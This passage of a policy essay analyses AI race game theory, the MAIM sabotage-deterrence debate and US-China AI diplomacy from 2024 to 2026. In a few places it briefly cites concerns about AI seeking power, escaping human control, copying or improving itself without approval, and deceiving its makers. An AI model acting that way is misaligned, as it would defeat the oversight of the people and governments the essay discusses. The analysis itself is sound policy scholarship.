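Suppose e is 1 and two teams know that their skill levels are 1.5 and 1.1. If the leader sets its safety at 0.7, the follower can win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3. The follower would then have almost a 30 percent chance of success, whereas losing would give it nothing. The leader therefore has to cut its safety too, to 0.4, which is the size of its lead. The follower could then only draw level by dropping every precaution, which would gain it nothing. The leader wins the race, with a 60 percent chance of disaster.

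Skill in the model is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is low, cutting corners matters more than skill. For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | µ = 2, e = 1 | µ = 2, e = 0.5 | µ = 1, e = 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nobody's skill, not even its own | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Both teams' skill | 42% | 23% | 67% |

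In the first two columns, the risk rises with each increase in what the teams know, because teams that know they are close also know that cutting corners will help them. The zeros call for some caution because, with e at 1, lowering µ from 2 to 1.9 raises the risk without any information to 5 percent. Lower enmity reduces the risk in both cases where the teams have information.

The race clearly forces a rival to speed up. It cannot show whether acting first in a crisis is an advantage, because the teams choose only once and neither can attack the other.

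### When a government would slow down

In later models, governments choose whether to race at all. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose between normal and faster development. The first to reach AGI gains A and the other gains B. If either chooses faster development, the extra danger reduces both countries' payoffs by c.

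Suppose A is 100, B is 20, and a country that hurries alone raises its chance of finishing first from 50 to 75 percent. Hurrying alone then adds 20 to its expected gain. If c is 10, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each will hurry whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If c is 30, neither wants to hurry first, but a country that expects its rival to hurry will hurry too, because it will lose the 30 either way.

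*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2025) argues that if a disaster would hurt the winner and the loser equally, the harm does not affect the choice between going first and going second. A worse disaster therefore does not restrain anyone, which contradicts the logic of assured destruction. The paper assumes that a race is already under way, that the rival will not stop, and that the runner-up gets almost nothing. On those assumptions, the RAND model gives much the same answer. Shared danger restrains a government only if it thinks its rival will hold back too.

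Tan's remedies include sharing the prize. In the RAND example, moving 20 from the winner to the loser would leave the winner with 80 and the loser with 40, and would cut the gain from hurrying alone from 20 to 10. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a more hopeful paper from May 2026, allows for the possibility that winning does more harm than good, in which case a moratorium can serve a country's own interest.

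*Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models two firms that advance until they decide to stop for good. If each firm sees immediately when the other has stopped, the race ends by a definite point, but if they find out slowly, both may race until disaster. When trust is moderate, however, finding out faster can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a second model, in which firms can slow down and start again while safety research advances at a steady rate. Suppose profits grow by 20 percent a year when both firms race, safety research advances half as fast as a racing firm, and the danger is constant whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research. The two firms then do better by advancing only as fast as safety research if racing carries a risk of disaster above roughly 10 percent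 a year, but not if the risk is lower. That threshold is very high, partly because the firms count only their own lost profits. Restraint also becomes harder if firms can hide their newest AI models, since a cheater can build a longer lead before its rival responds.

These findings can be reconciled with the 2013 model because they concern a different kind of knowledge. In that model, knowing how capable a rival is can tempt a team to cut corners. These findings concern knowing whether a rival has kept a promise to slow down, which makes it safer for a team to keep its own. Ideally, an inspection would reveal a lot about compliance and little about capability.

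All of these models assume players who calculate their best move. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had pairs of people repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development in a simple race. Unsafe choices brought larger rewards and moved a player ahead faster, but built up a risk that reached 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Early habits, the opponent's choices and fear of falling behind all pushed players toward unsafe development, and attitudes to risk alone could not explain their behavior. Volunteers in a game are a poor guide to how governments behave, and in this game the risk fell on the player who took it. The fear of falling behind would probably be stronger in a contest between great powers.

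### Mutual assured AI malfunction

None of those players can stop a rival by force, but *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argued that governments can and will. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They reasoned that a rival's bid for superintelligence endangers a government whether the rival keeps control of the system or loses it. They concluded that the threatened government will sabotage the project before it succeeds, and that a government that expects sabotage has less reason to pursue superintelligence.

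They named this "mutual assured AI malfunction," or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction. They believe the leading AI powers are already in this position, because large computing centers are hard to hide or protect. But they think governments need to work to maintain it. Each government should know what its rival will not tolerate and how the rival would escalate its responses, and should be able to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. Computing centers should be far from cities, and terrorists and reckless governments should not get large numbers of AI chips.

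Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to agree not to fortify their computing centers, and they cite the ABM Treaty as a precedent. They say the superpowers saw that missile defenses could upset deterrence and chose to preserve their mutual vulnerability. The treaty's record is less encouraging, because Soviet interests are enough to explain why Moscow signed, and each side kept trying to limit the damage it would suffer in a war.

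Assured destruction and MAIM also leave different things vulnerable. Under assured destruction, people were exposed but retaliatory weapons were protected, so neither side gained by striking early. Under MAIM, each side's AI project is exposed, and it is what the other side wants to destroy, which is closer to the vulnerable bombers that worried Wohlstetter in the 1950s. Mazarr makes the same objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War. Hendrycks later accepted part of this objection. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, he and Khoja (2025) wrote that MAIM rests on preemption rather than retaliation, and that critics should not judge it by the standards of nuclear deterrence.

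### Seeing the project and drawing the line

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, tested the idea against seven conditions for deterrence in *Refining MAIM* (2025). Three concern the red line: a rival cannot do what is forbidden without crossing it, others can see when it is crossed, and everyone knows where it is. Two more are that the government making the threat has the means and the will to carry it out. The last two are that the penalty outweighs the gain and that the rival responds to costs and benefits.

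MIRI found the red line the weakest part of the proposal. Hendrycks had suggested fully automated AI research, in which thousands of copies of an AI design the next generation without people. But progress toward that point comes in small steps, and a model that programs well will probably also be good at AI research. A rival could therefore advance gradually without ever doing anything that clearly justified sabotage. A nuclear attack, by contrast, is a clear red line, which Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, counts among the things that make assured destruction work.

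Hendrycks and Khoja replied that red lines can deter even when they are vague. They noted that the United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has tested it by bringing down the power grid. The argument is reasonable, but the example is not a close one, because a blackout is obvious once it happens, whereas a rival may not know that automated research has begun. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act.

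*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, is about the difficulty of observing a rival's AI progress. Foreign intelligence services can track chips and data centers much more easily than new ideas. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had needed far less equipment than rival American models. A government might also see a rival buy many chips for a national cloud-computing service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack the service. Spies who watch a rival's progress can also steal its advances, so the rival has reason to resist them.

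Schelling's 1958 rule shows how poor information affects MAIM. If a government expects to lose 100 if its rival gains control of superintelligence, and 20 if it sabotages the project and the rival hits back, sabotage has the smaller expected loss once the government puts the rival's chance of success above 20 percent. If it expected to lose 80 from sabotage, it could wait until it was 80 percent sure the rival would succeed, but then the rival might doubt that it would ever act. A smaller loss from sabotage makes the threat more believable but also encourages governments to act on weaker evidence. Protecting nuclear weapons, by contrast, made it easier to wait without making retaliation less believable.

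Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor information and the temptation to strike come from the race for superintelligence, and would exist even without MAIM. They say that agreed steps of escalation, inspections and regular talks would reduce both. Inspections would help, because they would move a government's estimate closer to certainty one way or the other. But MIRI points out that the plan is circular, because governments are supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage, yet they need inspections to know when to threaten it.

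Critics also doubt that sabotage would stop a determined rival. In the exercises that MIRI's essay describes, the American and Chinese players regularly sabotaged each other, but both kept going at a slower pace. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, that a government loses about as much by stopping its own program as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this point and reply that the threat would still make a rival spend money on protection and choose less risky methods.

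Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* put rough numbers on the argument. It gave a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 percent chance that China would then delay American development by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that Washington would back down. The chance of all three happening is about 25 percent. These figures are one researcher's guesses, but they show how quickly confidence in a theory falls when it depends on several uncertain steps.

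MAIM is unstable in a crisis because it rewards governments for sabotaging rivals early and for finishing their own projects early. Its effect on the race is mixed, because a government that feared sabotage might either slow down or hide its project and hurry.

### Resilience and restraint

RAND's writers have mostly sought stability by protecting AI programs from attack. Rehman and colleagues warned that MAIM could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror." Mazarr, who repeats the phrase, proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programs, and that Washington spread out and protect its computing centers, watch foreign progress closely and avoid falling far behind. Frelinger and Mueller recommend a similar policy in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), which they say is meant neither to win the race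 nor to slow it.

This is much closer to what Schelling and Wohlstetter meant by stability. If an attack on a country's AI would fail, nobody gains by attacking first. But protection does not slow a race, and it also prevents other countries from stopping a project that becomes dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore see heavy fortification as a possible sign of a bid for dominance.

The disagreement depends largely on how fast AI will improve. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, so there would be no single moment when one country could disarm another. Hendrycks and colleagues expect automated research to produce a sudden jump. If they are right, a country might protect its computers through resilience and still be vulnerable to what a rival's computers invent.

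*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) starts from the danger that a rival will go to war to stop American progress in AI. It argues that Washington should show restraint out of self-interest, since even winning such a war would do the United States extreme harm. It cites the claim that the United States built its nuclear forces for stability and not to win a war. The accurate American missiles built late in the Cold War fit that claim poorly, and Beijing, like Moscow then, might judge American restraint by what the United States builds.

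### Hidden launchers and hurried decisions

AI could also weaken the nuclear forces that have deterred war so far. Hendrycks and colleagues write that it could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, improve missile defenses, and use deception to hide what is happening. They also worry about AI-enabled cyberattacks on the systems a country depends on.

Suppose a country has 200 mobile launchers and an attacker can find and destroy half of them. If AI raised that share to 95 percent, the number of survivors would fall from 100 to 10. The attacker would still have almost no chance of destroying all 200, provided that each launcher's fate was independent of the others'. But a missile defense would have a much better chance of stopping ten missiles than 100, so the attacker would be more tempted to strike first. The country would also have a reason to build more launchers, since it would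 need 2,000 to have 100 survivors again.

Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. Command systems can be cut off from outside networks, and he thinks that dozens of warheads might survive a very sophisticated attack. His argument gives good reason to doubt that AI will make a first strike safe. But a frightened government might still believe that a rival's AI could disarm it, since American intelligence once greatly overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles.

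RAND's earlier work already focused on fear. *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018), a summary of a RAND study, described machines launching nuclear weapons on their own as unlikely and emphasized the greater danger that AI would encourage people to take terrible risks. A country that thinks its launchers are constantly watched may decide to fire them on warning, and faster weapons and analysis would leave its leaders less time to check whether the warning was false.

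### AI that builds better AI

Many people in the AI industry now see automated AI research as the most destabilizing step. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does research around the clock at 100 times human speed. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year.

If one laboratory reaches that point three months before its rival, it makes as much progress in those three months as it would once have made in 30 months. The rival then speeds up too and is still three months behind, but the gap in ability is ten times what it was. If the leader can use that gap to stop the rival from catching up, the lead becomes permanent. The rival therefore has three months to steal the work, sabotage it or accept second place, and a strong reason to automate its own research before doing so is safe.

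In July 2026 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. More than 1,300 computer scientists had signed by late September, according to Fudenberg and Koh. That month Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for slowing the most advanced AI to give safety research and institutions time to catch up. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk supported the call.

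Fudenberg and Koh report the objection that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of the leading companies. This objection has some merit because large companies can afford to meet rules that small ones cannot, but a proposal made out of self-interest may still reduce the danger.

The more serious objection is that a rival that did not wait could pass a laboratory that did. If research were running at ten times its old speed, for example, a laboratory that stopped for 90 days would give up 30 months of progress at the old rate. Waiting gives nobody a reason to attack and removes some pressure to hurry, but only if the other side also waits. Hassabis said in January that he would probably support a pause if every competitor joined it. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. An agreement between two countries might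 also be too narrow. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programs in 37 countries, and warns that the least cautious developer could decide the outcome for everyone.

Some American defense analysts reject the comparison with arms control altogether. The National Institute for Public Policy argues that AI is a general-purpose technology that nobody can count and cap like missiles, and that China would gain if everyone else slowed down because it is behind. The first point is a good argument against copying SALT, but a weaker one against limiting a specific activity such as fully automated research. The second resembles the problem of 1967, when Moscow had reason to wait because a freeze would have preserved an American lead, although now the leading country fears that a slowdown would let its rival catch up.

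### How Chinese experts describe the danger

Chinese experts often object to the idea of a race before they discuss how to make it stable. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing argues that talk of a race makes speed the priority, discourages both countries from sharing information about risks, and leads each to see the other's precautions as hostile moves. The first claim is close to what Armstrong and colleagues found in 2013, though they used mathematics and Xiao's argument is political.

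Xiao also describes a crisis that most American writing on MAIM treats as secondary. An AI system may fail because of a technical error or bad data, and the other country may mistake the failure for an attack. Because AI works quickly, officials would have little time to find out what had happened. This is the problem of false alarms that Schelling studied in 1958. A doctrine of secret sabotage would make it worse, since any unexplained breakdown might be an attack.

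Xiao puts great weight on misuse, including cyberattacks, dangerous biological knowledge and the growing abilities of groups outside government control. These threaten both the United States and China, and neither can remove them by winning a race.

The Chinese government has also considered the risk that AI will seek power and escape human control. This risk is listed in the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which the national committee for cybersecurity standards published in September 2024. The framework also lists misuse by people who want to make weapons of mass destruction, and foreign export restrictions that could cut off China's supply of chips and software. American officials would consider most of these to be safety problems, but they regard their own export controls as part of the solution.

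The American case for the controls is that they slow a rival and keep a lead that could be used for safety. They may well do so for a time, since Delaney thinks a shortage of computing power could leave China uncompetitive even if it had the same models. But the controls also give China a strong reason to hurry to make its own chips and to look for methods that need fewer, as DeepSeek did.

Chip controls could have a worse effect in a crisis. Hendrycks and Khoja write that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. By the same reasoning, controls that kept China far behind would make it more likely to attack American AI. China's complaint about the controls is therefore consistent with an American theory of deterrence, though it is also self-interested. Supporters of MAIM who also favor strict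 controls on chips for China have to explain why the controls would not make an attack more likely.

Chinese leaders may not think they are close to such a moment. Mazarr says most accounts of official opinion describe a gradual contest, in which using AI widely matters as much as having the strongest model. Delaney adds that influential people in China are more likely than Americans to doubt that today's methods will lead to superintelligence. Both are American readings of Chinese opinion. If they are right, Beijing has little reason to strike early, but also less reason to accept limits meant to prevent a danger it does not expect.

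### Five disputed acts

Neither government has published a list of the acts it considers destabilizing, so the table relies mainly on the experts and documents above. The Chinese entries are less certain because fewer Chinese sources address these acts directly.

| Act | Common American views | Chinese views |
|---|---|---|
| Training powerful models in secret | Destabilizing, because a rival cannot respond to a lead it cannot see | Also harmful, but Xiao blames the race for the secrecy |
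| Restricting exports of chips | Stabilizing, because it slows a rival and keeps chips from terrorists | Destabilizing, because it cuts off supplies and holds back China's development |
| Stealing a rival's model | Hostile, though Delaney notes that it could keep one side's lead from becoming decisive | A threat to security and property in the 2024 framework, which does not discuss its effect on the balance between countries |
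| Releasing a model's weights (the numbers that let anyone run it) | Disputed: some value the spread of innovation, others fear terrorists and rivals will use it | Mostly favorable, as shared innovation and a source of influence abroad |
| Strengthening cyber defenses | Stabilizing for RAND's writers; supporters of MAIM worry about protection that could shield a bid for dominance | Legitimate as a precaution, though Xiao warns that a distrustful rival may see it as hostile |

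## What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI and stability, 2024–2026

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on the risks of AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Biden and Xi had agreed to hold the talks when they met in California the previous November. The American delegation consisted mainly of technology and security officials. A diplomat responsible for relations with North America led the Chinese delegation, which suggests that Beijing treated the meeting partly as general diplomacy.

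After the talks, Washington said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. Beijing said it had objected to American restrictions on its AI industry and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI. On the day of the talks, Biden raised tariffs on Chinese semiconductors and electric cars.

The two governments held no second round of talks before Biden left office in January 2025. The main obstacle was probably their disagreement over American chip controls, which Washington saw as part of the solution and Beijing saw as the main problem. The American election and the quarrel over arms sales to Taiwan, which led China to suspend nuclear talks in July 2024, left little time to work around this disagreement. Each country co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI at the United Nations in 2024, but neither resolution was binding.

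### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." Both governments published this commitment, which confirms that both accepted it.

The Lima wording covers only the last step in a nuclear decision. The United States had gone further in 2022, promising to keep a human involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2024 about 60 countries endorsed similar language at a conference in Seoul, but China did not. Under the Lima wording, an AI system could still analyze radar data and report that enemy missiles were approaching. A human would make the final decision, but might have only minutes and no independent way to check the warning.

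Both governments probably gave up little by making this promise. No leader had shown any wish to let a machine start a nuclear war, and Xi has kept tight control over the armed forces. The promise is also nearly impossible to verify, because satellite images can reveal missile silos but not whether a person or a machine made a decision. It is still useful, because an official in either country who proposed automatic launch would now have to argue against a public commitment by the president.

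### Two accounts of the Beijing summit

In May 2026 Trump visited Beijing, and the two governments announced a new description of their relationship. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) called it "a constructive relationship of strategic stability on the basis of fairness and reciprocity." The rest of the fact sheet is mostly about trade. It describes new boards for trade and investment as the "cornerstone" of the agreement, and lists Chinese purchases of aircraft and farm products and renewed access for American beef to the Chinese market. It mentions neither AI nor Taiwan.

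The Chinese account was much more political, as Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations showed by comparing the two in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*. Liu reports that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said stability meant keeping competition within "proper limits" and respecting each country's "core interests" and path of development. Wang also tied stability to the three joint communiqués of 1972, 1979 and 1982, in which the United States set out its position on Taiwan. In the Chinese account, Xi called Taiwan the most important issue between the two countries and warned that mishandling it could lead to conflict.

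Neither version matches the Cold War meaning of strategic stability. The American version omits what would give either country a reason to strike first or race for new weapons. Parts of the Chinese version could be relevant to those incentives, since a war over Taiwan is the most likely path to nuclear war between the two countries. But respect for a path of development is a political demand that could cover almost any American policy Beijing dislikes, including limits on chips.

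The wording shifted in China's favor by September, at least in Chinese documents. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the relationship as based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity." Beijing kept the two American words and added "respect" before them. "Respect" stands for Wang's points about core interests and development. The title of the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) includes only the two American ideas.

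### Progress or a hidden disagreement?

The argument for the common phrase is that governments often have to start talking before they can agree on the subject. Liu calls the result of the Beijing summit a "mutually useful ambiguity." She thinks the summit created a mechanism, a vocabulary and a political rhythm for managing the rivalry, and that regular contact can reduce miscalculation. An official in either country who wants to set up a hotline or a working group can now say that the president has endorsed the goal.

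Christopher Nye of the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, argues against it in *Beijing Redefines Stability as Non-Interference*, which compares the phrase with earlier Chinese labels for the relationship. In 1997 the two countries agreed to build a "constructive strategic partnership," and in 2011 they had a "cooperative partnership." In 2013 Xi proposed a "new type of major-country relations," which Washington never endorsed. The 2026 label is the first to replace partnership and cooperation with stability alone as its main idea.

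Nye also found that Beijing tends to use "constructive" and "stable" for relationships in trouble. Xi told the Japanese prime minister in October 2025 that China wanted a "constructive and stable" relationship. A week later Beijing reacted angrily to her remarks about Taiwan, and in January it tightened export controls on Japan. Nye concludes that the label for the U.S.–China relationship is really a demand for non-interference. Beijing could use it to present a future American tariff, export control or arms sale to Taiwan as a breach of the agreement.

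The history of the labels is good evidence that Beijing expects less from Washington than it once did. It is weaker evidence that Beijing plans to assign blame, which Nye infers from how broad the phrase is. Beijing had an early opportunity to use the phrase to blame Washington in November, when the United States announced new chip restrictions three days before a summit. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) instead quotes Xi as saying that relations had kept a generally stable and positive course. China was hosting that summit and had reasons to be polite, so it may still make the accusation later.

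Washington's experience with Moscow supports both views. Biden and Putin opened a dialogue in 2021 without defining strategic stability. Their diplomats met within weeks, but Russia later used the dialogue to press its demands on NATO. China could similarly bring Taiwan into talks on strategic stability, and its own definition of the term would justify doing so.

The danger is smaller for AI, because China's list of the September agreements has the AI talks and the "strategic stability" relationship as separate items. On paper, the two governments can discuss a malfunctioning AI model without settling what stability means. But China could still suspend the AI talks over Taiwan, as it did in 2024 with nuclear talks that were also separate from Taiwan on paper.

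### The September agreements

Officials prepared the AI agreements during trade talks. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the teams had discussed AI during their economic consultations just before Xi's visit to Washington. According to Berkowitz, Treasury Secretary Bessent concentrated on setting up a channel for AI incidents. This arrangement gave AI a powerful American sponsor, but it also left the subject to officials who were bargaining over tariffs at the same time. At SALT, by contrast, the head of the US arms control agency led the American delegation.

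Xi's visit lasted from 23 to 25 September. Each government then published its own account of what they had agreed on AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
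| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The two texts are almost the same apart from the name of the technology. They match much more closely than the accounts of the Beijing summit in May, which shows that officials had negotiated the wording. Both also refer to the "next" exchange, so officials apparently counted the talks before the summit as the first.

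The White House said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence," as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also reported. If they did, the Chinese government was ignoring the agreement within a day and was still ignoring it in November. In Xinhua's longer Chinese-language report on the Shenzhen summit, Trump proposes more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence," while Xi speaks of "artificial intelligence."

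Researchers keep "superintelligence" for a future system far beyond human ability, but Trump uses it for AI in general. The difference could affect what the two countries report through the incident channel. They may have nothing to report yet if the channel is for superintelligence in the researchers' sense, whereas a faulty chatbot could qualify under Trump's usage. The Chinese wording, "AI incident," avoids this confusion but is hardly more precise.

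The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw these working-level arrangements as an attempt to make stability depend less on the two leaders getting along. By 28 September the Chinese government had called the AI dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing the technology, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

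### What the incident channel could do

News reports compared the channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban crisis. Bessent wanted it to let each government alert the other quickly when something went badly wrong with one of its own country's AI models. But as of 17 November the two governments had not said publicly which incidents were serious enough to report, who would staff the channel, or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

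Such a threshold affects how much a country can learn from a warning it receives. Suppose an American AI model damages a Chinese computer network, and Chinese officials think an accident and an attack are equally likely. If the two governments have agreed that such an event requires a warning, the United States might send one after 90 percent of real accidents. It might also send one after 30 percent of deliberate attacks, pretending that they were accidents.

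| Chance that it was an attack, as Beijing sees it | Clear threshold | No threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before any news from Washington | 50% | 50% |
| After a warning | 25% | 33% |
| After silence | 88% | 53% |

The last column assumes that without a threshold, Washington would send a warning only 20 percent of the time after an accident and 10 percent after an attack. Beijing then learns almost nothing from silence, because Washington would usually be silent anyway. With a clear threshold, Beijing learns something from either a warning or silence.

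However, a clear threshold can make an unreported accident look like an attack. In one accident out of ten in this example, Washington fails to send the warning, perhaps because the company that runs the model has not noticed the problem or has not told the government. Beijing would then be almost 90 percent sure that it was under attack. A threshold therefore works well only if governments learn about incidents quickly from their own companies. A warning is also useless if an attacker would send one just as often as an innocent government would, so it needs to include details that the other side can check.

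Governments may also decline to use a channel. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister refused a call from the American defense secretary. China suspects that such channels help the United States provoke it. It may be less suspicious of an AI channel, because an escaped or stolen model could harm China whether or not American forces were nearby.

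### Chips and the Shenzhen summit

On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover chips in data centers outside China, where Chinese companies could rent computing power without importing the hardware, according to AsiaOne. Bessent said the most advanced chip China could still buy with a license was Nvidia's H200, a second-tier product. He said Chinese companies had ordered few of them because China was trying to develop its own chips.

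Trump and Xi met three days later in Shenzhen, where Xi was hosting the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) group. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control." On the same day, Trump told the APEC meeting that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). At a conference in Shanghai in July, Xi had called for shared rules and technical standards. So the two governments still disagree, as they did in Geneva, about whether AI rules should be worldwide.

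The declaration that Trump and Xi issued with Putin that day did not settle this. Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026) lists UN reform, energy security, the International Criminal Court and nuclear risks among its subjects, but not AI.

### Bessent's rule on military decisions

On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. He gave two versions of the rule, that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

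The two versions would have very different effects. Many warships carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a sailor would react too slowly. The first version might forbid such a gun if it used AI, while the second would allow it. The second would also allow an AI system to choose thousands of targets once a general had approved the operation.

The Chinese accounts of the summit mention no military rule. Xi's remark about human control covers all AI, civilian and military, but Xinhua presents it as something the two countries should do, not something they had agreed to. Beijing may have accepted the rule in private and left it out of its public accounts, or Bessent may have turned a general remark by Xi into a specific promise. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that a week later neither government had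 explained how the rule would work.

Earlier Chinese policy makes private agreement plausible. In 2022 China told a UN conference on weapons that fully autonomous lethal weapons were unacceptable if, among other things, nobody could stop them after launch. This description is so narrow that it covers few weapons anyone plans to build. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which leaves commanders wide discretion. Both governments could therefore accept Bessent's second version without changing what they do.

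The 2024 Lima statement is narrower than Bessent's 2026 rule but much firmer, because both governments published it in nearly identical words. Bessent's rule rests on an interview with one American official who was describing his president's achievements.

Bessent also said that the agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Xi has no reason to share Bessent's belief that an American lead makes the world safer, and chip controls meant to preserve that lead are among Beijing's main complaints. The two governments can agree that people should control AI and still disagree about which country's AI is the threat.

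### Before the Miami summit

As of 17 November, the November round of the AI dialogue was still due, and the Chinese accounts of the Shenzhen summit do not mention it. It is unclear whether the round took place before the end of the month. A missed date would not mean much by itself, since SALT began more than a year later than Johnson and Kosygin had planned. But the two governments would have to use the dialogue to agree on thresholds for the incident channel.

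So far, Washington and Beijing have made a promise about nuclear weapons, agreed to set up a channel, and accepted the general idea that humans should stay in control of AI. That idea is the closest they have come to a common view of what makes AI dangerous. It covers accidents and hasty decisions, which are part of crisis stability, but it does not settle whether a lead in AI, a secret training project or an act of sabotage would be destabilizing. The two governments have published no joint list of destabilizing acts.

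None of the agreements on AI has yet required either government to give up an AI project or a weapon it wanted. The 1972 ABM Treaty, by contrast, required both superpowers to give up the right to build nationwide missile defenses. The AI agreements are therefore weaker evidence of a shared idea than the treaty was, and even the treaty turned out to rest largely on interests.

In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi also agreed to draw up an "action plan" for their relationship of strategic stability. The plan could become the first document in which the two governments say what they mean by the phrase, but Xinhua gave no date for it. Their next meeting is due in mid-December, at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami. The issues left for that meeting are mainly tariff cuts on about $30 billion of each country's goods and the future of a tariff truce.

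## How a shared concept for AI might be built

The officials who draft the action plan can draw on discussions of AI and national security that American and Chinese experts have held since 2019. Diplomats call these meetings track-two dialogue because the experts do not represent their governments. The Pugwash meetings of the 1960s served the same purpose for missile defense.

### Talks between experts

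One series of talks brings together the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Xiao Qian's center at Tsinghua University. John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, led the two teams in the early years. R. David Edelman, a former White House technology adviser, has taken part for seven years. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he discussed the fears the two countries share about AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological risks.

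MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, write that the talks helped prepare the government meeting in Geneva in May 2024. They also write that the talks led to a 2026 Brookings report on a common understanding of the risks from non-state actors, such as terrorists. The evidence of influence is weak, because both writers also publish with Brookings and the Geneva meeting produced no joint text that could be checked for the experts' ideas.

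The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in 2023, have produced more specific texts. They bring together leading computer scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who teaches at Tsinghua. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants declared that unsafe AI could pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes," as quoted in Lawfare, an online magazine on law and security. They also proposed red lines, including that no AI should copy or improve itself without human approval, or deceive its makers about whether it can cross the other lines.

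Six months later, China's AI safety framework listed the danger that AI would escape human control. The scientists may have influenced it, but the timing does not prove it, since Chinese officials could have read about the danger in many places. None of the American–Chinese texts published in 2026 limits AI that improves itself.

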